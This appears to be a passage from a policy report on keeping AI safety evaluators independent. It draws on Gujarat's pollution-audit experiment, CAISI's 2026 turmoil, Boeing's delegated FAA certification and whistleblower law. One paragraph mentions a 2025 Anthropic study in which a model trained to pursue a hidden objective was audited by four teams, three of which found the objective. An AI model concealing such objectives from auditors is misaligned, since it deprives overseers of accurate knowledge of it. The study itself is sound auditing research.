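The agent's instructions need the same protection. If an executive could quietly add a sentence about "priority customers", the agent would apply it to every application, and the executive would not have to pressure anyone. The company should treat any edit to the instructions as a policy change, require two approvals, and record the date and the names of the people who made it. The instructions should state each rule as a requirement and leave out the size of the fine for breaking it.

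## Choosing, paying and placing safety auditors

The keyholders who open access to a model rely partly on what safety auditors have found in it. If an auditor's report omitted the model's ability to break into hospital networks, both keyholders could follow every rule and still approve a dangerous customer. An executive in a hurry may therefore find it easier to pressure the auditor than the keyholders. Five choices affect how well the auditor can resist: who selects the auditor, who pays, who can end the contract, who may publish the results, and who checks the work.

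### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and sent a report to the state regulator.

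Under the scheme, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Even so, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees.

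Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 factories that qualified for the audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They picked 233 at random for new rules in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

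- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

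Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the factories still under the old rules and found that ordinary audits had badly understated pollution. Auditors reported that 7 percent of these factories were over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the repeat readings put 59 percent over it. Some auditors apparently just wrote down a number within the limit. Seventy-three percent of their particle readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

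Under the new rules, that figure fell by about 80 percent, to roughly five in 100. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories they had been assigned than at the factories that had hired them. This suggests that an office with unreliable auditors may not need to replace them if it can change the terms they work under.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also polluting less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal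 limit hardly changed.

The way the regulator penalized factories probably explains this. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in over 70 percent of cases. It did so in fewer than 10 percent of cases when pollution was below one and a half times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. AI developers have even less to fear from CAISI, which cannot block a release whatever its evaluators find.

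Because the researchers introduced the reforms together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, so the bonus probably helped. Duflo and colleagues think each reform depended on the others. Without repeat readings, a factory could add a bribe to the flat fee, and if factories still chose their auditors, those known to be lenient would still win contracts. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people repeating the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

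### How developers choose and pay their evaluators

In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, in any industry, the audited company hired the auditor directly. Private evaluators of AI models mostly work the same way. The developer decides whom to invite, how long before release testing starts and how much of the model evaluators can access. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* points out that the companies can limit these firms' access and do without their evaluations.

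Some evaluators charge developers for testing. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, has refused payment for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Refusing the fee removes one reason to please developers, but METR still needs them to give it access to their next models.

An evaluator may need the developer's permission to publish. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, which was not true of METR's other published reports. OpenAI had shared confidential information for the evaluation, so it had a fair reason to check for trade secrets, but a right to approve the whole report goes well beyond that. A better contract would give the developer perhaps ten working days to mark specific secrets for removal, then let the evaluator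 publish the rest and state how many passages it had removed.

Random assignment could work for AI audits, with some changes. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer organisations can test an advanced model for dangerous abilities, and one that is good at cybersecurity may know little about biology. If only three firms qualify, assigning them at random will achieve little while each hopes to sell the developer other services. The body that assigns auditors should therefore bar them from other paid work for the developers they audit.

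The central fund is easier to copy. Developers could pay a levy based on, for example, how much computing power they use for training, and the fund could pay evaluators a flat fee that covers a thorough test. It is harder to decide who should run the fund. An industry association would answer to the developers, and a government office would answer to politicians who may want a particular model released. If the law fixed the levy and a public lottery assigned the evaluators, fewer decisions would be open to influence under either body.

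The developer should not be able to end the contract either. In Gujarat, a factory had to keep its assigned auditor for the year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. AI evaluators need that time because they often have to build new tests for each kind of model. Two or three years would probably be long enough to make that work worthwhile without letting the evaluator and developer become too close. If the evaluator does poor work, the assigning body can end the contract and give its reasons.

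### What the law asks of developers

American law has so far let AI developers decide how to choose, pay and place safety auditors. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state's 2025 Transparency in Frontier AI Act instead requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how far outside evaluators were involved in testing a new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators could probably comply by saying so.

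The federal government relies on promises from AI companies. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and in November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

The European Union's code of practice commits its signatories to bring in independent external evaluators for models that pose systemic risks. The developer chooses the evaluator, and can skip the external evaluation if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

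The EU has stricter rules for online platforms. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest ones to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor cannot have sold the platform related services in the previous year, and cannot charge a fee that depends on the result or stay for more than ten years in a row. These rules would be a sensible minimum for AI audits, but they may not be enough. The platform still picks the auditor, and Gujarat's scheme also limited how long auditors could work for the same client and penalized false reports.

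Some proposals could make the problem worse. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. The original version also offered developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits, so they would have had good reason to look for the most lenient certifier. A state could offer such protection and avoid this problem by assigning each developer a certifier.

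### CAISI loses two directors and stops publishing

Government evaluators do not depend on fees from developers. CAISI does need developers to send it models, but in 2026 the pressure on it came mainly from within the administration.

The administration first picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the centre, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. In April, days after he started, the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to The Wall Street Journal's account, carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's models, which was a reasonable argument against appointing him. But the administration knew where he had worked when it chose him, and it could have kept him out of decisions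 about Anthropic.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over the centre in late April and resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman became acting director while also running the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a job he had held for less than three weeks when Fall resigned. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

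The centre had meanwhile lost much of its public role. In May, White House officials told it to take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of a classified process for testing what models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order provides for consulting Commerce through NIST and does not mention CAISI.

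Within about a week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. Its evaluators kept testing models for use inside the government.

Under the procedure for conflicting orders, the evaluators were probably right to comply. In 2025 Lutnick instructed the centre to lead unclassified evaluations, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, but he does not appear to have required it to publish them. A superior can normally decide what to publish.

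It was less clear whether Cairncross was their superior, because he works at the White House and the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. Reuters relayed a report that in about April Lutnick had invited him and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the centre. If so, Cairncross may have had authority over the evaluators, but a junior evaluator could hardly have known that. The evaluators should have asked for the instruction in writing, with an end date and Lutnick's or Raman's signature.

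An end date for the pause in publishing reports would have been useful. The centre had paused to carry out the order, which gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the new testing process. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November, three months after the deadline, the centre was still not publishing them.

The plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House came in the autumn, followed by the request to report there informally. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

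No published account describes anyone asking an evaluator to change a result. But an informal reporting line would make such a request easier to hide, because no one has written down who may instruct whom. Evaluators can protect themselves if, before briefing anyone, they sign and date each result and store it where neither the White House nor Commerce can edit it. A superior who disagrees can then add a comment but can't replace the finding.

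### The case for secret results and the case for public ones

The officials who wanted more secrecy had good arguments. A detailed account of which attacks a model can carry out could help criminals choose a model and a target. The NSA also knows about weaknesses in American systems that it can't discuss in public, so it can run tests that a civilian centre cannot. Secrecy also keeps tests useful for longer, because developers may train a model on published questions, even by accident, and its score would then mean little.

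In a June letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, Republican Senator Ted Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was needed but asked them to let CAISI keep publishing where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

Publication also protects evaluators from pressure. Once a report is public, a superior can't quietly change its conclusion, and outside researchers can try to reproduce it. If a result is classified, most of the people who can read it work for the president. Some members of Congress can also see it, but they can't ask for it unless they know it exists.

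The argument for secrecy applies mostly to the details of attacks and the test questions. The centre could keep those classified and still publish the model's name and version, the dates of testing, the kinds of ability it tested and an overall rating. It could give developers 90 days before publishing, the time security researchers commonly give companies to fix a software flaw. After that, it would publish unless a named official signed a reason for withholding the rating. This would make it much harder for a temporary halt to become indefinite.

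CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British equivalent, the AI Security Institute, according to Associated Press. With more money, the British institute employs a larger staff and runs more of its own tests, so it depends less on developers' accounts of their models. It can also compete a little better for researchers who might otherwise join a developer.

The institute's legal position is not much stronger than CAISI's. It is part of a government department, it was not created by statute, and developers give it access voluntarily. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced a sharper focus on security and crime, without needing a vote in Parliament. It has kept publishing, including a December 2025 report on trends in what models can do. But a minister could probably tell it to stop publishing, as the White House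 told CAISI. Its larger budget would not prevent that, although a statutory duty to publish might.

### Checking an audit without a meter

The engineering colleges in Gujarat could check an auditor because everyone agreed on how to measure particles in a chimney, but nobody has an agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. The result of a test depends on the instructions the evaluator writes, the tools the model can use and how many attempts it gets. An evaluator who wants to please the developer may be able to produce a reassuring result without inventing a number, just by testing for two days instead of ten or leaving out a tool that a real attacker would have.

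Even an honest evaluator can check the wrong thing. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by Associated Press, gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. An evaluator who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight will miss any serious mistake it made while booking it.

The simplest substitute for a repeat reading is to rerun the test. The developer keeps an exact copy of the model, the evaluator keeps complete logs, and another team repeats a selection of the tests. This will expose invented results but not a weak test, because repeating a weak test will produce the same reassuring result.

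The assigning body can find weak tests by giving the model to a second evaluator who uses different methods and has not seen the first report. If the second evaluator gets the model to break into a test network and the first reported that it couldn't, the first test was too weak. A successful break-in should count for more than a failed one, because it proves that the model has the ability, while a failure may only mean that the evaluator didn't try hard enough.

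The assigning body can also secretly plant a flaw and see whether the evaluator reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal for inspections. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what it was. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its inner workings or training data, failed. A planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, so this kind of test can't measure an evaluator's skill precisely. But the Anthropic result suggests that a developer can weaken an audit by restricting what the evaluator sees, without putting pressure on anyone.

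Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part of the Gujarat design to copy. If an AI evaluator's bonus depended on agreeing with a second evaluator, both would have a reason to guess what the other would say, and the safest guess would usually be that the model is fine. A bonus for finding planted flaws would avoid this, as long as evaluators could not easily tell which models had them.

AI audits also need a higher rate of checking than Gujarat's. Each reading there had a one-in-five chance of being repeated, so an auditor who falsified ten had about an 89 percent chance that at least one would be repeated (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An AI evaluator may complete only two or three major audits a year. If the assigning body checked one audit in five, the evaluator could easily go several years without a check, so the assigning body should recheck part of every major audit.

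### Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the regulator

AI developers also have their own employees do much of their safety testing. The aircraft maker Boeing has long had a similar arrangement. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets more than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on its behalf. They answer to the FAA for this work, but Boeing pays them.

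Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Gates reports in *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary* that Boeing engineers who assessed the aircraft's safety had failed to flag fatal flaws, and that the company had largely kept details of changes to the flight control system from the FAA's engineers. The employees who worked for the FAA were then surveyed about pressure from management.

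| Survey | Who took part | Reported pressure or interference | Feared retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2019 | 60% of roughly 1,000 | 44% | 37% |
| FAA, 2021 | 32 employees | 35% | – |
| Boeing, 2022 | 71% of just over 1,000 | just under 14% | 24% |

The FAA's figure covers employees whose concerns suggested they could not work independently, so it is not directly comparable with Boeing's. It is also imprecise because it is based on only 32 people. Boeing's figures suggest a real improvement, but the company commissioned the surveys. In addition, 14 percent of those who replied in 2022 is still about 100 engineers. Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who ran the 2022 survey, said around 20 percent of staff at any large multinational fear retaliation. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA engineer, called the result terrible and said no one should fear retaliation.

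One Boeing employee described having to explain to a manager why they had refused to approve something. The company then looked for another engineer in the unit who would approve it, according to WTTW News' *US Examining Boeing's Treatment of Safety-Related Employees* (2021). Gujarat's factories had looked for lenient auditors in the same way, but Boeing could look among its own staff. Other Boeing employees said the pressure was not always open and could come from fellow engineers trying to stay on schedule, according to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*. An AI evaluator whose colleagues have spent months working towards a launch date probably feels similar pressure.

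The first reforms changed who managed these employees. The FAA had proposed fining Boeing $1.07 million, partly because staff in two units reported to managers outside the approved structure, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Boeing later reorganised the management of all its FAA representatives. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports that the FAA also wanted annual surveys and direct reporting of undue pressure. A 2020 law stopped the FAA from handing a company some work on safety-critical designs until the agency had checked the company's assumptions about how people would use them.

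An expert panel required by the same law reviewed the results in 2024. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, found that the new structure had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate when they set salaries or ranked staff for furloughs. Some managers who decided on pay and promotion might also have to investigate safety reports from their own teams. That April the engineers' union, SPEEA (2024), said that two FAA representatives had received damaging performance reviews after standing firm under heavy pressure. This is the kind of retaliation the panel had warned about, but the union was in a legal dispute with Boeing over the case, so its account is not neutral.

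An AI developer that moves its evaluators out of the product division should also have someone outside that division, such as a board committee, decide the evaluators' pay, promotions and layoffs.

Moving safety audits to a government agency helps with pay but does not end the pressure. In a survey of the FAA's own safety staff, reported by FlightGlobal, field employees said they faced strong pressure from industry. They also worried that the agency had delegated too much.

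The FAA's strongest remedy was to take back work it had delegated to Boeing. It stopped the company from issuing the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, and in 2022 it renewed Boeing's wider authority for three years instead of the usual five. But in August 2023 FAA officials, citing steady improvement, asked their superiors to let Boeing issue the certificates again. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's data showed quality getting worse, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). In January 2024, before senior officials had approved the request, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The inspector general told the FAA to set measurable criteria before returning any authority.

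In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. It returned the work fully to Boeing in July 2026, after eight months of data that it said showed consistent quality (FAA, 2026). Alternating weeks also made it possible to compare the two groups of inspectors. If Boeing's passed noticeably more aircraft than the FAA's, pressure on Boeing's staff would be one likely explanation.

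AI models differ too much for a developer and a government centre to take turns in this way. They could instead split each model's tests at random, with the developer's evaluators running half and the government's running the rest. If the developer's half regularly made models look safer, the centre would have good reason to rerun those tests.

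## Protecting staff from dismissal and giving them somewhere to report

Evaluators can lose their jobs over a sound result that a superior dislikes, and so can export officers who insist on an unfavourable rating. Rules that limit when an employer can dismiss staff may help, as may outside bodies that staff can report to. Government export-control staff have some of both protections. AI companies can dismiss most American employees at will, so the staff who manage model access depend mainly on whistleblower laws, some of them very new.

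### Dismissal only for cause

In *Opinion and Order*, a federal court ruling, Furman (2026) sets out the main protection for career staff. Under the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, an agency may remove them "only for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", and must first give them notice and a chance to respond. Poor work and misconduct count as cause, but opening an investigative lead that the guidance requires does not. A superior who wants to dismiss a specialist for opening one therefore has to find another reason and defend it on appeal.

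BIS's specialists and criminal investigators, and CAISI evaluators with permanent appointments, have this protection once they finish a probationary period, usually of one or two years. But the Act mainly covers dismissals, demotions and long suspensions. A superior can usually give an officer's file to someone else, or move the officer to dull work at the same pay, without showing cause.

On 3 June 2026 President Trump removed protection from dismissal from about 8,000 career posts by moving them into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. Until then only about 4,000 political appointees could be dismissed at will, according to WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026), so the order roughly tripled the number of at-will staff. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had first expected to move about 50,000 posts. MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order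 Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career* reports that 97 percent of the posts moved are at GS-15 (the highest grade below the executives) or above.

The order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (Federal Register, 2026), lists the posts it covers by title. At BIS, these include export policy analysts, several kinds of supervisory analyst and a director of outreach, compliance and adjudication, so many of the people who write the rules lost their protection from dismissal. The order does not cover BIS's criminal investigators, export compliance specialists or export control officers, so the staff who visit data centres kept that protection. At NIST, CAISI's parent agency, it covers a few policy advisers.

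Staff in the new category can be dismissed without notice, a chance to improve or an appeal. Agencies still may not punish them for whistleblowing or for their politics, but according to OPM's *Questions and Answers on Schedule Policy/Career Final Regulations* (2026), each agency, rather than an independent office, enforces this ban. If Commerce dismissed a BIS analyst for warning about a chip sale, the analyst would have to complain to Commerce.

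A senior official said in June that there were no plans to add more posts to Schedule Policy/Career. By August, however, agencies had begun advertising jobs as in that category or planned for it (Wagner, 2026, *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*). Democracy Forward and Protect Democracy already had lawsuits against the new category when Trump signed the order (FedScoop, *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order*).

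The government has also argued that the Constitution lets the president dismiss some protected staff without cause. In July 2025 the Justice Department dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor. It cited Article II, which sets out the president's powers, and gave no reason, although her reviews had been "outstanding" for six years. On 26 October 2026 Judge Furman ruled the dismissal unlawful. The department says it will appeal, according to The Pulse of NH's *Judge rules Trump DOJ ‘unlawfully’ fired Maurene Comey*.

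Comey's victory also shows that protecting people's jobs can do little to protect their work. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* reports that the judge reinstated her only on paper, with back pay up to the December in which she took another job. She won about five months' pay, fifteen months after losing her post, and other prosecutors had long since taken over her cases. If a fired export investigator won on the same terms, the chips under investigation would probably have been shipped by then.

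Other courts are considering the same question. In *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*, Chuzi (2026), a lawyer for dismissed employees, finds support for that position in a second ruling, the Comans case. Wagner (2026), in *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*, explains that in June the full Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit agreed to hear a challenge to such firings, a step it reserves for its most important cases. In Comey's case the government argued that the president must have full control over people who investigate and prosecute. If higher courts agree, BIS's criminal investigators could lose their protection without Congress changing the law.

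### An appeals board that can run out of members

A dismissed federal employee normally appeals to the Merit Systems Protection Board. An administrative judge, who is a career employee of the board, decides first, and either side can then ask the board itself to review the decision. The board has three seats and needs two members to rule.

The Merit Systems Protection Board has often had too few members to vote on cases. It had no quorum between January 2017 and March 2022, and 3,793 cases piled up, according to its *Lack of Quorum and the Inherited Inventory*. Its members had cut that backlog to nine cases when the board lost its quorum again in 2025, after Trump dismissed one member, Cathy Harris, and another retired. By September about 1,300 petitions were waiting, Mondaq reports. The Senate restored the quorum in October by confirming James Woodruff.

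An agency can take advantage of such a gap. Suppose a judge orders BIS to take back a dismissed investigator, and the bureau asks for a review that nobody can carry out. The investigator normally receives a salary in the meantime, but BIS can keep them out of the office if it decides their presence would be too disruptive. An agency could have kept someone away from a case for the whole five-year gap if it paid their salary.

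Even with two members, the board often lacks a second vote. By April 2026, one of them had stepped aside more than 140 times because of earlier jobs, according to FedSmith's *What Federal Employees Need to Know as MSPB Recusals Undermine Review Process* (2026). When that happens, the judge's decision usually stands. Henry Kerner, the acting chair, steps aside from cases involving the Office of Special Counsel, which he used to run. Many whistleblowers take their complaints to that office.

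The members themselves also have little protection from dismissal. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not require the president to show cause before dismissing a member of the FTC. It declined to hear Harris's case the same month, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026). Woodruff's term runs until 2032, but the president can probably end it at any time, and the president's departments are the opposing party in nearly every appeal.

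In July 2026, OPM issued rules that move several kinds of appeal from the board to OPM itself, according to Wagner (2026) in *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*. Heckman (2026) reports in *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members* that the administration has also limited that board's power to challenge dismissals, arguing that the secretary of state has the final say.

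Liz Oyer, the Justice Department's pardon attorney, lost her job in 2025 over her refusal to recommend that the actor Mel Gibson regain the right to own a gun. She has called the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) "a dead end" and is suing for reinstatement, according to Wagner (2026), in *Former pardon atty calls MSPB ‘a dead end,’ sues for reinstatement*. An export specialist dismissed for refusing to sign a favourable rating might face the same choice between a slow board and an expensive lawsuit.

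### Three departures from BIS

Matthew Borman and Eileen Albanese were both leaving BIS in early 2025. Borman had worked there for more than two decades and was its leading expert on the export regulations, and Albanese had run its Office of National Security Controls. At the time, James Rockas, a political appointee briefly in charge of the bureau, was holding up many new licence applications for review.

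It is plausible that Borman and Albanese were pressured to leave, but there is no direct evidence of it. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* could not establish whether BIS had dismissed anybody, and a third senior official who left at about the same time had long planned to retire. William Reinsch, who once ran the bureau, later wrote in CSIS's *Management Matters* that experienced career officials "were forced out", but he did not name any of them.

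The evidence about Liz Cannon is stronger. She ran the BIS office that restricts risky Chinese and Russian technology in the United States, so she regulated imports and domestic sales rather than chip exports. She resigned in January 2026 after what people familiar with the matter called a pressure campaign by senior officials. The bureau had put one of her deputies on administrative leave the week before, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Pushes Out Key Officials Focused on China Tech Threat*, which carried The Wall Street Journal's account.

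Tenure rules gave the three little protection because BIS is not known to have formally removed any of them. The law presumes that people who resign do so voluntarily. To appeal, they must prove that the agency coerced or misled them, which is hard if the pressure came in meetings and hints. Paid leave does not count as removal either. Career executives, who usually fill posts as senior as these, are easier to move than other staff. Once a new agency head has been in place for 120 days, the agency can reassign them, sometimes to another city. Because signing a resignation usually gives up the appeal, anyone in this position should speak to a lawyer first.

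The administration may have had a legitimate reason to replace Cannon, since it had paused new measures against China during trade talks and was entitled to want a director who agreed with the pause. Nobody has reported that a superior asked her to break a rule. A law that let her stay regardless of what her superiors wanted could have blocked a lawful change of policy. A senior Commerce official said her office would keep enforcing its existing rule on cars with Chinese or Russian software.

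The departures still weakened the bureau. Former officials told Export Compliance Daily that BIS was already "one employee deep" in many areas of technology. Cannon's office had used its powers only twice, once against the Russian software company Kaspersky and once on connected cars. In *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy*, Sherman (2026) argues that a later administration could rebuild the office but would struggle to remove the Chinese technology that had entered American systems in the meantime.

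### The special counsel and the inspector general

Federal employees who face retaliation can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates and can ask the appeals board to order a remedy. The law protects people who report a breach of the law, gross mismanagement or a serious danger to the public. Since 2017 it has also protected anyone who refuses an order that would require breaking a rule or regulation, which would cover the specialist asked to enter a false rating. But the president can dismiss the special counsel too. Trump dismissed Hampton Dellinger in February 2025, and an appeals court let the dismissal take effect.

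Officers who talk to reporters have less protection. The whistleblower law does not cover public disclosures that another statute forbids, and the Export Control Reform Act keeps licence information confidential. Even former Commerce officials would speak to CBS News only anonymously.

Staff at BIS and CAISI can also go to the Commerce Department's inspector general, who must keep a complainant's name confidential unless disclosing it is unavoidable. In November 2026, the inspector general's office opened an evaluation of BIS's oversight of advanced chips. The office can demand any of the department's records for this evaluation, including emails about stalled cases, and can subpoena documents from companies such as Nvidia. The department can discipline current employees who refuse to answer the office's questions.

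It generally cannot compel people outside the government to testify. Officials who have left BIS can therefore refuse to talk, and they may include those who objected most. A subpoena also can't recover the messages that Nvidia's chief executive says he routinely deletes.

The inspector general can recommend changes but can't reopen a case or put a company on the Entity List. If the office finds a particularly serious problem, it can send a report to the secretary, who can add comments but must pass it to Congress within seven days. This lets the office reach Congress even when the secretary is part of the problem.

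A president can remove an inspector general, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 without doing so. A federal judge found this unlawful but did not reinstate them, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

### Telling Congress

The confidentiality rule for licences has an exception for Congress. Either the chair or the most senior minority-party member of a committee that oversees export controls can request licence information. An officer who knows that a file exists can tell the committee what to ask for.

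Reporting to a committee also depends on its members taking an interest. In February 2025 a former senior official wrote to every member of the Senate Banking Committee that the acting head of BIS was personally deciding applications after other departments had agreed on them. The official believed this broke the law. He told Export Compliance Daily that he got no replies. Two of the senators, or their staff, said they hadn't known about the hold on licences.

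*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that House Democrats opened an investigation into Nvidia's influence on the Commerce Department after the scandal became public in November 2026, and that Senator Maria Cantwell called for a broader investigation. As the minority, the House Democrats could not issue subpoenas on their own.

The annual report that BIS must send to Congress is more dependable because it doesn't rely on anyone coming forward. But it gives totals, which change little if a superior drops one company's case. The report therefore does more to maintain the number of end-use checks than to protect any particular officer.

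### Whistleblower laws for AI company staff

Employees who manage model access at AI companies have no tenure, so their protection depends on what they may report, and to whom, without the company punishing them.

| Law | Status | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act |
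| EU AI Act, with the 2019 whistleblower directive | Protection applies since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and in some cases the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US federal) | Pending in Congress | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, or failure to deal with a serious danger | Regulators, Congress or a superior |

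California's AI law leaves out many of the people who might see wrongdoing. It protects employees who manage the risk of a critical incident. That probably includes someone who vets applicants for a cyber model, but probably not an account manager who sees an executive waive the vetting. Outside auditors are not employees, so the law doesn't protect them. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a breach of the law, but breaking a company policy is often legal, so an employee who reports it may not be protected.

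The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Removing a filter for one customer might not meet that threshold. An employee may do better to report a breach of the Act itself, which requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework. If the framework requires two approvals and an executive skipped one, the employee can report that without having to predict a catastrophe.

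Large developers in California must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and update them every month on what it is doing about the report. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The European rules cover more people, including auditors who work under contract, and put the burden of proof on the employer. But an employee in San Francisco who sends a report to the AI Office may have only American law to rely on if the company retaliates.

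The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill some of these gaps. Employees could complain to the Labor Department, go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days, and win reinstatement and double back pay. The company could not make them sign these rights away. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company.

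None of these laws stops an executive from dismissing someone on the spot. They let the person sue afterwards, and a rich company may decide that removing a safeguard immediately is worth paying for a lawsuit later.

### Whether protection changes what staff do

Whistleblower laws have not obviously made federal employees safer. In *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), the Merit Systems Protection Board compared its surveys from 1992 and 2010. In both years, about a third of the employees who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats, even though Congress had strengthened the law in between. The surveys recorded employees' own perceptions, and some may have blamed an ordinary setback on their report.

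Employees in the 2010 survey also said their decision to report would depend more on whether the agency would act on the report than on whether they would suffer for it. If control staff think the same way, they will rarely use a protected channel that doesn't lead to action. This fits what happened at BIS, where investigators reportedly took their cases to the FBI because it could act on them.

In the Brazilian survey, officials who felt insecure in their jobs were as willing as others to object openly. This is some evidence against the fear that at-will staff will stay silent, but a BIS policy analyst now has less job protection than most of those officials had.

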